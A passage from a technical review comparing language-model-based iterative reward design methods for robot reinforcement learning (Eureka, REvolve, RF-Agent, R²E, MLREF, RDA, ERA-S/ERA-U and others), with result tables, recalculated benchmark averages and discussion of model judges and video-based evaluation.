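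They also tested whether revision helps by having the model write 30 designs without feedback. On the four tasks they tried, the best of these performed far worse than the design from a 30-step search. This test is more demanding than the one in the Eureka paper, which stopped after two rounds. However, the searches are unreliable on hard tasks. Of five searches on the task with several rooms, two found designs that succeeded 76% and 69% of the time, and the other three never got above 10%. The paper's main result comes from the best of the five.

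### Revising the movement as well as the reward

A language model can also design a reference motion for the robot to follow, such as the sequence of poses in a handstand. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboForge, in which GPT-6 Astra works as an agent that designs the motion, writes a reward for following it, trains a policy and examines the result. If the robot fails, the agent decides whether to change the motion, the reward or both, and trains a new policy from scratch. It can train up to three policies per task.

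The researchers compared RoboForge with a small Eureka-style search that also used GPT-6 Astra but could revise only the reward. They also tested a one-shot version of RoboForge that stopped after the first policy. The 19 tasks used four simulated robots, including an ostrich and a gorilla that GPT-6 Astra had designed. Fifty-seven people watched videos of the policies and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot did the task and how well it moved.

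| Method | Policies per task | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka-style search | 4 | 2.10 |
| One-shot RoboForge | 1 | 3.60 |
| Full RoboForge | up to 3 | 3.97 |

Most of RoboForge's lead came from having a reference motion. The one-shot version scored 1.5 points higher than the Eureka-style search with a third of the training budget, and revision added another 0.37. Revision helped most on MicroDuck, a small two-legged robot whose average rating rose from 3.30 to 4.03. It also helped the gorilla do a handstand, because the agent had it fold its legs inward before turning upside down, which kept it balanced.

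The Eureka-style search is a weak stand-in for Eureka. It tried four candidates in two rounds of two, while Ma and colleagues trained up to 400 policies per task. If one revision in ten beats its parent, as assumed earlier, a round of two produces an improvement only 19% of the time, compared with about 81% for a round of 16. The small search also had no ready-made fitness function, so GPT-6 Astra had to choose the best candidate without one. Its language model was much stronger than the original's, but that can't fully make up for so few attempts.

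RoboForge and the Eureka-style search could use the same total amount of training, so the comparison is a fair test of what to do with a small training budget. With only three or four policies to train, designing a motion worked much better than revising the reward alone. The experiment doesn't show which approach would work better with 400 policies.

When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same training budget without telling it which approach to use, it made reference motions for 16 of the 19 tasks and revised them for seven. Its policies had an average rating of 3.61, about the same as the one-shot version's.

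## Which search strategy works best under equal conditions?

No search strategy has come first in every fair comparison. In the largest one, REvolve beat the other published methods, but a greedy search with a few simple changes did better still. The original papers can't settle the question, because the three methods differ in several ways at once and had different training budgets:

| | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
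|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps to build on | The best reward of the latest round | Sub-populations made up of the first drafts and later rewards that matched their group's average | Every reward, in a tree |
| How it chooses parents | Takes the latest winner | At random, favouring fitter groups and members | By value, number of visits and the language model's estimate |
| What history the model sees | The parent and its reward reflection | One or two parents, with scores and feedback | The parent and, for some actions, its ancestors or rewards from other branches |
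| Who or what judges | A written fitness function | People, or a written fitness function in the automatic version | A written fitness function |
| Policies trained per search | 80, with five searches per task | 112 | 80 or 512 |

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of policies, the same language model and the same learning algorithm. The comparisons below do this, using REvolve's automatic version. Each was run by a group introducing its own method, and that method had the highest average each time. The groups' results for other methods are therefore better evidence than the results for their own.

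### The IsaacGym averages depend on one task

With 80 candidates per search, RF-Agent beat Eureka in three comparisons and REvolve in the two that included it. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the rewards and reported average human-normalised scores over seven tasks of 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. Chang and colleagues, who developed R²E, reran all three on six of those tasks with Qwen3-Max, and the scores were 2.15, 1.85 and 1.46 respectively. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, reran RF-Agent and Eureka on all seven tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores were 2.62 and 2.13.

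Much of RF-Agent's lead comes from the cabinet task, where the human reward barely beats the sparse one, so the human-normalised score exaggerates every gain. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, one more percentage point of success on the cabinet raises the score as much as an extra 0.94 of speed on the ant. With GPT-4o, the cabinet accounts for more than half of RF-Agent's total. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score, but none of these averages uses that cap.

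The next table recalculates the averages from the published score for each task, with and without the cabinet.

| Language model | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | Eureka, no cabinet | REvolve, no cabinet | RF-Agent, no cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.46 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
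| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.13 | not tested | 2.62 | 1.64 | not tested | 1.49 |

Two published averages for REvolve don't match its task scores. Gao and colleagues report 0.67 with GPT-4o-mini (the task scores give 1.06), and Chang and colleagues report 1.85 (the task scores give 1.97). The 0.67 average would fit a cabinet success rate of about zero, but the same table lists 19%, so one of those two numbers is probably wrong.

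Without the cabinet task, REvolve and Eureka are nearly level, with REvolve slightly ahead in two tests and slightly behind in the third. RF-Agent still leads in three tests, but by much less, and it falls behind Eureka with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of its deficit there comes from the humanoid, which ran at 7.95 under Eureka's reward and 5.56 under RF-Agent's.

Leaving out the cabinet task is a little unfair to RF-Agent, which had a higher success rate than Eureka in all four tests of it (for example, 82% against 38% with Qwen3-Max). This is evidence for tree search on that task, but it shouldn't outweigh the combined results from the other tasks.

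RF-Agent has no clear lead on the two-handed tasks either. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, Eureka averaged 66% over ten of these tasks and RF-Agent averaged 65%. Across all 17 tasks, Eureka scored higher on 11. This fits the rerun with MiniMax-M2.7 described earlier, in which Eureka beat RF-Agent on all three tasks.

### R²E and MLREF

The two newer methods both try to stop the search from losing good work. R²E keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles:

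- The **Explorer** sees the best reward and another from the pool, and has to write something different.
- The **Guardian** makes careful adjustments to the best reward.
- The **Evolver** combines the best reward with another from the pool.

After an initial round of 16 drafts, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round, and its share falls to zero by the fifth. On the Allegro Hand, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9 consecutive successes, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's. The Explorer is meant to find new ideas, so a low average does not necessarily mean it is failing. Chang and colleagues also tested a fixed split between the roles, which did worse than the changing split on all four tasks they tried.

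R²E had the best score on all six IsaacGym tasks in the paper's test. It averaged 2.49, or 1.36 without the cabinet task, compared with 1.26 for RF-Agent. It also had the highest success rate on all eight two-handed tasks.

In tests of R²E, all four tasks did best with a pool of five rewards and worst with a pool of 16. The ant, for example, reached a speed of 7.26 with five rewards, 6.86 with three and 3.84 with 16. The likely reason is that R²E picks some parents at random from the pool, so a larger pool means weaker parents. Keeping more candidates therefore helps only if the search is still selective about which ones it develops.

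MLREF keeps a pool of individual reward components instead of whole rewards. The language model gives each component a name and a description before writing its code, and later rounds can add, delete, modify or rewrite components one at a time. In each round, MLREF makes three versions of the pool, builds one reward from each version and trains a policy with that reward. It then merges the versions that did well enough, keeping the better copy of any component they share. If all three did badly, it goes back to the previous pool.

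MLREF sets the weights of its reward components partly with the language model and partly by measuring how closely each component's value followed the policy's fitness during training, allowing for a delay between the two. Measuring this correlation requires no extra training, unlike the weight search in URDP. However, it doesn't show whether a component caused the improvement or rose because the policy was improving anyway.

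Liu and colleagues report that MLREF beat the next-best method by 25.2% on the IsaacGym tasks, but this lead also depends on the cabinet task, in which MLREF opened the cabinet almost every time. Without that task, MLREF averages 1.56, below Eureka's 1.64. On the two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average of the three methods, 71%, although it came first on only two of the ten.

Removing the component pool cut MLREF's performance to 73% of the full system's, averaged over three tasks. Nearly all of this loss came from block stacking, where success fell from 31% to 9%. The full system's success rate on that task had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that keeping components helps.

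### An independent benchmark

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides the strongest comparison. Its benchmark, BIRD, describes each method as a list of settings for one shared program, so two methods that make the same choice run the same code. This keeps small coding differences, such as how a method breaks ties, from affecting the results.

The researchers compared six published methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, for a total of 40 policies, except that CARD trained only four. The 21 tasks came from four simulated benchmarks:

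- ten Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer;
- five MuJoCo tasks with simple bodies, such as a hopper or a swimmer;
- four Assistax tasks in which a robot arm helps a person, for example by feeding them;
- two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling.

BIRD's biggest advantage is that it repeats the whole search, while the IsaacGym comparisons only retrain the final reward. BIRD ran ten searches per method on each Meta-World and MuJoCo task and five on each of the other tasks.

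BIRD also uses different measures for selection and final scoring on the 11 of the 21 tasks that are outside Meta-World. On these tasks, methods that use a written measure rank their candidates by return under the reference reward, but the final comparison uses another measure, such as the distance the robot travelled. A method therefore gets less credit for exploiting the measure it selects on. On the Meta-World tasks, the two measures are the same.

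REvolve was the strongest published method on three of the four benchmarks. On HumanoidBench it came behind RDA, which uses a model judge instead of a written measure. The other methods could not be reliably separated because their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict test. Two equally precise averages differ significantly once they are about 2.8 standard errors apart, but their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. The comparison may therefore have missed some real differences, though probably not large ones.

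CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect given that it used only about a tenth as much simulated experience. This is encouraging for anyone who can train only a handful of policies.

### Which design choices help?

The researchers also tested 30 design choices one at a time by adding each to Eureka, RDA or CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and five searches for each combination. To compare tasks, they divided the change in score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

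- **Choosing the best moment in training.** The system evaluates the policy from the point where its return under its own reward was highest, instead of the policy at the end of training.
- **Summarised feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the evaluation.
- **Task success as fitness.** The search ranks candidates by whether they complete the task.
- **A longer history.** The language model sees the last four turns of the search.

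Some of these four apparent benefits could be due to chance. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% intervals would still show a false benefit for about one. Four is more than chance would usually produce, but relying on any single one would be unwise.

Four changes to how the search selects candidates showed no clear benefit: using two sub-populations, keeping 16 survivors, selecting from all earlier rounds, and always revising the best reward found so far. The last result is surprising because Eureka doesn't carry its best earlier rewards into later rounds, which looks like an obvious flaw. This may matter less in practice because Eureka saves the best reward and returns it at the end.

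Giving the model feedback on individual reward components also showed no clear benefit, and neither did having it write a design thought before the code. Both had seemed important in the original tests of Eureka and RF-Agent. Stronger language models may need less of this help. Claude Opus 5 can probably plan a reward without being told to, whereas GPT-4o-mini may have needed the prompt. This is a guess, because BIRD did not vary the model.

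A choice that shows no clear benefit may still have an effect. The intervals reflect differences between only nine tasks, so a choice that helps a lot on two and does nothing on the rest would look inconclusive. Some choices may also work only in combination, as crossover needs a population to draw on.

### More rounds or more candidates?

A budget of 80 trained policies could be spent on 80 first drafts, 80 successive revisions of one reward, or something in between. Ma and colleagues showed only that two rounds of 16 candidates beat 32 first drafts. The BIRD paper tested a wider range by running Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with 1 to 80 candidates per round.

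With a total of 16 candidates, the way they were divided into rounds made no difference on seven of the ten tasks. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, and spreading the candidates over more rounds helped.

With 80 candidates, even this advantage disappeared. A single round of 80 first drafts, with no feedback, did about as well as five rounds of 16. Its success rate was 1 percentage point higher over all ten tasks and 4 points higher on the three hardest, both within the margin of error. Starting with large rounds and shrinking them, or the reverse, also made little difference.

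The total number of drafts may matter because a larger first batch leaves less room for revision to help. If one first draft in 20 were good enough to solve the task, a batch of 16 would have a 56% chance of containing at least one good draft, and a batch of 80 would have a 98% chance.

Revision should therefore matter more on tasks where good first drafts are very rare. The results for R²E point this way:

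| Rounds × candidates per round | Total | Ant speed | Allegro Hand successes | Pen cap success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 60% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 90% |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 24.07 | 92% |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 | 95% |

Five rounds of eight candidates beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, despite using fewer candidates in total. Beyond five rounds, extra candidates per round seem at least as useful as extra rounds. The number of rounds also changes how R²E divides work between its roles, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding rounds. But Jaswal and colleagues also found that 30 designs written without feedback did far worse than a 30-step search on their tasks.

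The best search strategy probably depends on the task. If a small batch of first-draft reward functions already contains a success, it is reasonable to use the budget for more drafts, and policies can be trained on all of them at the same time. If every draft fails, it makes more sense to use the budget for several rounds of revision.

### Do revisions bring rewards closer to the human one?

A search might improve because its rewards gradually approach the one an expert would write. The BIRD researchers tested this by measuring the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, using a measure called EPIC. It first removes differences due to a kind of reward shaping that cannot change which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a set of recorded movements, and turns it into a distance:

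D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they agree perfectly and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. The researchers measured it on movements from policies that could already do the task. They tested Eureka, RDA, CARD and a system designed for the racing game Gran Turismo, with ten searches per task.

The generated rewards were fairly close to the reference rewards from the start. On Meta-World, the average distance was about 0.2 for Eureka, RDA and CARD, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. On MuJoCo, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45.

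Ma and colleagues had found much weaker correlations between Eureka's rewards and human ones. The two results may not conflict, because Ma and colleagues used movements from training, studied harder tasks, and did not remove shaping. Claude Opus 5's training data may also have included the public benchmarks.

Revision generally did not bring the rewards closer to the human-written one. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Distance was also almost uncorrelated with performance (−0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo). The search can therefore find better rewards without reproducing the human-written one.

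The researchers also take this as evidence that later rounds mostly adjust coefficients. It supports this claim less strongly, because two very different rewards can be equally far from the reference reward. Measuring the distance from each reward to its parent would test the claim more directly.

### A greedy search with simple improvements

If most of the elaborate choices add little, a simple search with the right details might do as well. The BIRD researchers tested this by starting from RDA, which is greedy, and trying 24 configurations on four difficult Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

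1. The language model writes a design thought before the code.
2. The search evaluates each policy at its best moment in training, judged by its own reward.
3. The model judge gives a score on a continuous scale.
4. The judge also sees information about the simulator's state.
5. The search keeps its current best reward until a new one beats it.

ERA-S is identical to ERA-U except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of a model judge. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second when every search by one method was compared with every search by another on the same task. The order stayed the same after the researchers removed all seven tasks they had used during development, so ERA-S and ERA-U were not just tuned to those tasks. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve. The paper is less consistent about ERA-U, ranking it second overall but also placing it above every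 supervised method except REvolve. The gap between ERA-U and REvolve is probably too small to matter.

Both recipes still build only on the single best reward, but unlike in Eureka, a bad round can't replace a good parent with a worse one. A greedy search can therefore beat population-based and tree searches, at least with 40 policies per search.

The comparison with REvolve may be unfair because ERA-S, ERA-U and RDA start each new policy from the best one so far, while REvolve trains from scratch. After five rounds, an ERA policy could have had up to five times as much training as a REvolve policy, as in ROSKA. Some of the lead over REvolve may therefore come from extra training instead of better rewards. Extra training can't explain the whole lead, though, because RDA has the same advantage and ranks below both ERA-S and ERA-U.

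It is also hard to say which of the five additions matters most. One of the last configurations before ERA-U had a design thought and was only 1 percentage point better than RDA. ERA-U was 21 points better, but between the two the researchers had added the checkpoint rule, turned off early stopping and raised the budget to 40 policies. RF-Agent's tree, tested in the same series, gained 8 points, with an interval from −6 to 21. Some searches with a tree also failed completely on two of the four tasks.

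ERA-S is the best-supported choice for someone who can train about 40 policies and has a written measure of success. It is also simpler to build than REvolve or RF-Agent.

### Why do the comparisons disagree?

RF-Agent leads in most of the IsaacGym tests but does not stand out in BIRD. One likely reason is that its tree stayed small, since forty candidates allow only eight first drafts and four expansions. At the first expansion, every draft has one visit, so the bonus for rarely visited nodes is the same for all of them. RF-Agent therefore picks the highest-scoring draft, as Eureka would, unless the scores are close and the language model's estimate changes the ranking. That leaves only three expansions in which the tree could lead RF-Agent to a different choice from Eureka's.

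The number of candidates can't be the whole explanation, though. RF-Agent lost to Eureka in the MiniMax-M2.7 rerun, which used 128 candidates, but led in the test by Chang and colleagues, which used only 80.

The language model may matter more. Without the cabinet, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka was 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with Qwen3-Max, and it trailed by 0.15 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the Shadow Hand, where R²E led Eureka by 4.0 successes with Qwen3-Max but only 1.7 with GPT-5.4. A stronger model writes better rewards under any search strategy, which would leave less for a better search strategy to add. The pattern is suggestive, but each figure seems to come from a single search per task, and the lead did not shrink on the ant.

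The tasks also differ in how well they can distinguish between search methods. The published methods had already reached the ceiling on six of BIRD's ten Meta-World tasks, so those tasks can't show which method is better. BIRD used a modest learning algorithm because a stronger one would have solved several tasks under almost any sensible reward. IsaacGym's robot-hand tasks leave more room for a better search to score higher.

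REvolve's success is harder to explain. Hazra and colleagues used 13 sub-populations for 16 candidates, while BIRD used three for eight candidates so that none would be nearly empty. If the IsaacGym reruns kept the original 13, they may have tested a weaker version of the method. But BIRD found no clear benefit from adding two sub-populations to other methods, so having fewer sub-populations may not explain REvolve's success.

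The prompts also differed. BIRD gave REvolve a short, structured description of each environment, as in the original method, while Eureka and RF-Agent received the full source code. Part of REvolve's lead could come from that description rather than from its evolutionary search. Giving all three methods the same description would be an easy way to test this.

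## Can the search run without a written measure of success?

Eureka and RF-Agent need a written fitness function, which is hard to supply when an agent should win a race with good sportsmanship. REvolve's human evaluators can judge such behaviour, but watching every policy is slow. Several newer systems use a model judge instead. This works fairly well when a video shows whether the policy succeeded, or when the judge also gets numbers from the simulator. It works less well when success depends on something like force.

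### One round of RDA

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, present RDA, in which GPT-5 writes the rewards, judges the policies and plans the revisions. The search is greedy, like Eureka's, with five rounds of four or eight candidates. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. A round goes as follows:

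1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into seven subtasks, such as standing upright, placing both hands on the back of the box, and stopping it within 0.1 metres of the goal.
2. It writes eight rewards with components that follow the subtasks, and RDA trains a policy under each.
3. RDA records three episodes per policy. For each episode, GPT-5 receives 20 images, the reward code and the values of the reward components. It scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
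4. RDA averages the scores and keeps the reward with the highest average.
5. GPT-5 rewrites the subtask that did most to cause unwanted behaviour, if there is one.
6. It revises the reward to match, which produces the next eight candidates.

In one recorded episode, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and shoved. GPT-5 gave full marks for getting behind the box and lining it up, and half marks for the other five subtasks, for an average of 0.64. Its explanation was that the reward for forward motion had overshadowed the reward for hand contact. It rewrote the hand subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push.

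The new reward function multiplies the reward for pushing by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the reward for pushing is now zero. This fixes the problem that GPT-5 described, but the code measures each hand's distance from the centre of the box's rear face, so the full reward would require both palms in the same place. A natural push, with the hands 20 cm either side of the centre, scores only about 0.36 per hand.

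RDA removes the need for a written measure that ranks the policies, but it still uses a written measure of success. GPT-5 can read the simulator's success condition, and its prompt asks for a large bonus in the reward when the policy meets that condition. In the package episode, this bonus stayed at zero, which was one reason GPT-5 concluded that the box had stopped short.

### Does RDA follow instructions better?

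Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four humanoid tasks. They compared it with the benchmarks' human-written rewards and with a version of Eureka that used the same model, instructions and training budget. They measured success with each benchmark's own check. To measure alignment, meaning how well the behaviour followed the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos from 1 to 5 and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

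| Method | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse reward | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher humanoid figures for the dense reward, 0.25 and 0.08, but this doesn't change the ranking. The two search methods are close on the tabletop tasks, except that only RDA learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded more often but RDA followed instructions better. For example, Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the goal.

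Each method therefore did better on the kind of measure that guided its search. RDA chose policies that GPT-5 rated highly, and GPT-4.1 also rated them highly. The researchers used a different model for the final ratings to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may share biases. The study has no human ratings of alignment to compare with the models' ratings. The package result is still believable because the difference between throwing a box and pushing it is easy to see.

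In a further test on the charger and package tasks, most of RDA's improvement over Eureka came from analysing recorded behaviour. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised Eureka's alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis raised alignment to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but barely changed alignment.

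The judge makes the search more automatic, but the search still takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues report 20 to 40 GPU hours for a search on a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

### Racing in Gran Turismo

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a model judge for car racing in the video game Gran Turismo 7. (Michel Ma is not the Ma who led the Eureka project.) The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They compared their agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward function experts had refined over a long period.

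In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the judge's earlier preferences. If a reward agrees with P out of n preferences, its score is

(2P − n) / n,

so it gets 1 for agreeing with all of them and 0 for agreeing with half. This is similar to CARD's check on recorded successes and failures, but it doesn't need anyone to define success. The filter probably helped little here. Ma and colleagues found that it predicted the better policy comfortably above chance only with about 100 preferences, and a search had collected just 30 by its last round.

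The system then trains the five policies and compares every pair. GPT-4.1 receives up to three minutes of each policy's driving, in 15-second clips, and describes matching clips from the two policies side by side. A language model reads all the descriptions and picks the better policy. The system ranks the policies with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into ratings, much as Elo does. Because the system compares every pair once, this gives the same order as counting wins. A person then watches only the top-ranked policy, instead of all five, and writes comments for the next round.

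The researchers ran ten searches with the full system, ten with only one reward written per round, and ten with a model's description in place of the person's comments. In the tests, each final agent started last in a field of 20 cars. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy | Best agent's distance behind the leader |
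|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | | | 318 m |
| Human expert | | | 549 m |

Beating GT Sophy in three searches out of ten is a strong result, especially as the validity rule favours GT Sophy. But only three searches without human comments produced an agent that drove cleanly enough. The same kind of judge picked the winners in those searches, so the difference comes from the comments. The model's prompt barred it from describing any behaviour as good or bad, while people were free to do so. A model that could criticise the driving might have narrowed the gap.

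Ma and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the game to judge pairs of agents. These people agreed with each other 79% of the time and with the model judge 74% of the time. They saw only the video, while the judge also received the simulator's data on the cars for every frame. Most of the judge's accuracy came from that data, since it agreed with people 71% of the time with the data alone and 63% with the video alone, when guessing would give 50%.

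### Letting the model write the measure

A language model can also write the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) does this with a system called LEARN-Opt, which works from a description of the robot and the goal, without the simulator's source code. A language model proposes a way to measure success, then writes one program that calculates it from recorded states and another that ranks the candidate reward functions. LEARN-Opt makes three analysers this way, and they vote on the best candidate in each round.

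This avoids the problem of judging from images, since a program can read a robot's speed exactly. But the program measures only what the model included in it, and Hazra and colleagues see the same weakness in human-written measures.

The researchers ran ten searches per task with GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that used human-written metrics. They then trained new policies under each final reward with different random seeds, and the table gives the average over the ten searches.

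| Task | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own metrics | LEARN-Opt, human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet (share of steps with the drawer open) | 36% | 7% | 15% | 16% |
| Quadcopter (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Pole balancing (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

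On average, LEARN-Opt did better than Eureka on two tasks and worse on three, and both did worse than the original reward on all five. Cardenoso and Caarls emphasise the best of the ten searches, where LEARN-Opt beat Eureka on three tasks and the original reward on four. But they used the human-written metrics to identify the best search. Someone without such a metric couldn't identify it that way, so the averages are a better guide to what they would get.

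Human-written metrics helped a lot on the ant and the quadcopter and made little difference on the humanoid and the cabinet. On pole balancing, results were worse with them, probably by chance. A simple measure such as speed is still worth using if one is available.

### What a video doesn't show

The authors of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked how well anyone can judge these tasks by eye. Two of them rated 257 video clips for how fully the policy had completed its task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the benchmark score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

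| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping a person) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Careless rating is unlikely to explain the low figures, because the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on the clips they both watched. The figure for Assistax is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.76.

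On Assistax, success requires the tool to touch the person with suitable force. A picture shows where the tool is but not how hard it presses, and from the camera's distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the skin or hovering just above it. They gave the arm credit for reaching a plausible position, so their ratings are higher than the benchmark scores.

Speed is hard to see because it depends on both distance and time. The model judge in these experiments receives 20 images from an episode of up to 1,000 steps, so consecutive images can be about 50 steps apart. A robot could take a stride or stumble and recover in between. If the camera also follows the robot, it is hard to tell from the robot's position in the picture how far it has travelled. People watching the full clips also had trouble judging speed, particularly when the robot moved oddly.

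The humanoid result has a second cause. The raters gave low marks to policies that scored fairly well on the benchmark, because they didn't regard the movement as walking or crawling. In those cases, the benchmark may be at fault rather than the raters.

On poor policies, Claude Opus 5, the model judge, matched the benchmark scores about as closely as people did. On good policies, its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. This could limit a search, because the judge would become less useful once the policies got good. But a judge that scored every good policy too low by the same amount would still rank them correctly.

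The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at the clips themselves, and then re-rendered them from better angles. They also found some inaccurate task descriptions. The human raters could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. Researchers should probably give a model judge the same option and have a person check a sample of its clips before the search starts.

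Vision-language models can misjudge a policy even when they are given facts from the simulator. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), three such models rated policies for making a four-legged robot trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. They used videos from three angles and facts from the simulator. A policy from the fixed-menu method of Yu and colleagues got 4.61 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.67 for ROOT's policy. But on a measure that combines survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, Yu's policy scored 10% and ROOT's scored 87%. Another method's policy got 3.94 from the models and 0% on the measure. The measure multiplies its four parts, so a low score doesn't show which part went wrong, but these policies failed badly in some way that the ratings didn't reflect.

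### Can an unreliable judge still guide a search?

A judge can be wrong about many policies and still improve the search, as long as it tends to favor the better ones and describes faults usefully. ROOT, for example, is a tree search in which Gemini 3.1 Pro watches each trained policy and describes its faults. Language models then use the record of past attempts to choose which reward to revise.

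Sadikoglu and colleagues removed parts of ROOT and tested the resulting versions on three unusual gaits, such as a sideways crab-crawl. Without the record of past attempts, average accuracy on measures calculated from the simulator fell from 51% to 11%. Without the video feedback as well, it fell to 2%. The video model isn't used to calculate those measures, so its descriptions seem to help, although the researchers didn't repeat the searches to see how much the results vary. People preferred ROOT's policies to those of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait, so the preference was very slight at the lower end.

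ERA-U, the improved version of RDA, provides the best evidence that a search can work without the benchmark score. It never receives that score during a search, yet it ranked above every published method that does, except REvolve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used benchmark scores to choose ERA-U's design, but applying the finished method to a new task doesn't require them.

ERA-S, the version of ERA-U that has a written measure of success, had the highest average of all the methods on nine tasks. ERA-U had the highest on three, and the two tied for the best on another. These counts leave out one task that every method solved. A written measure is therefore still better when there is one. ERA-U's high overall rank is also partly due to the choice of tasks, since ten of the 21 come from Meta-World, where success is easy to see.

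When the benchmark tested design choices one at a time, asking the judge to rate the same behaviour several times showed no clear benefit. Repeated ratings can average out random errors, but they can't reveal a contact force that none of the images show. For a task that depends on contact force, giving the judge the force reading makes more sense.

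## Do the rewards, and the method, carry over to new conditions?

The search method carries over to new conditions better than the rewards it finds. Searches with language models have produced working rewards for unusual simulated tasks, for physical robots and for training a language model in mathematics. But the search picks a reward because it worked in one environment, with one learning algorithm and one set of physical constants, and the reward can fail when any of these changes.

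### The same driving reward in new scenes

Hazra and colleagues trained new policies with the best driving rewards from REvolve and Eureka, and with the expert's reward, in two scenes that the searches had not used. One had marked lanes and a completely different landscape, but similar traffic. The other had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring around the agent. The table shows how long each policy lasted on average, and its written fitness in the busier scene.

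| Driver | New landscape (out of 1,500 steps) | Heavy traffic (out of 1,000 steps) | Fitness in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 | 0.57 |
| Expert-designed reward | 710 | 71 | 0.48 |

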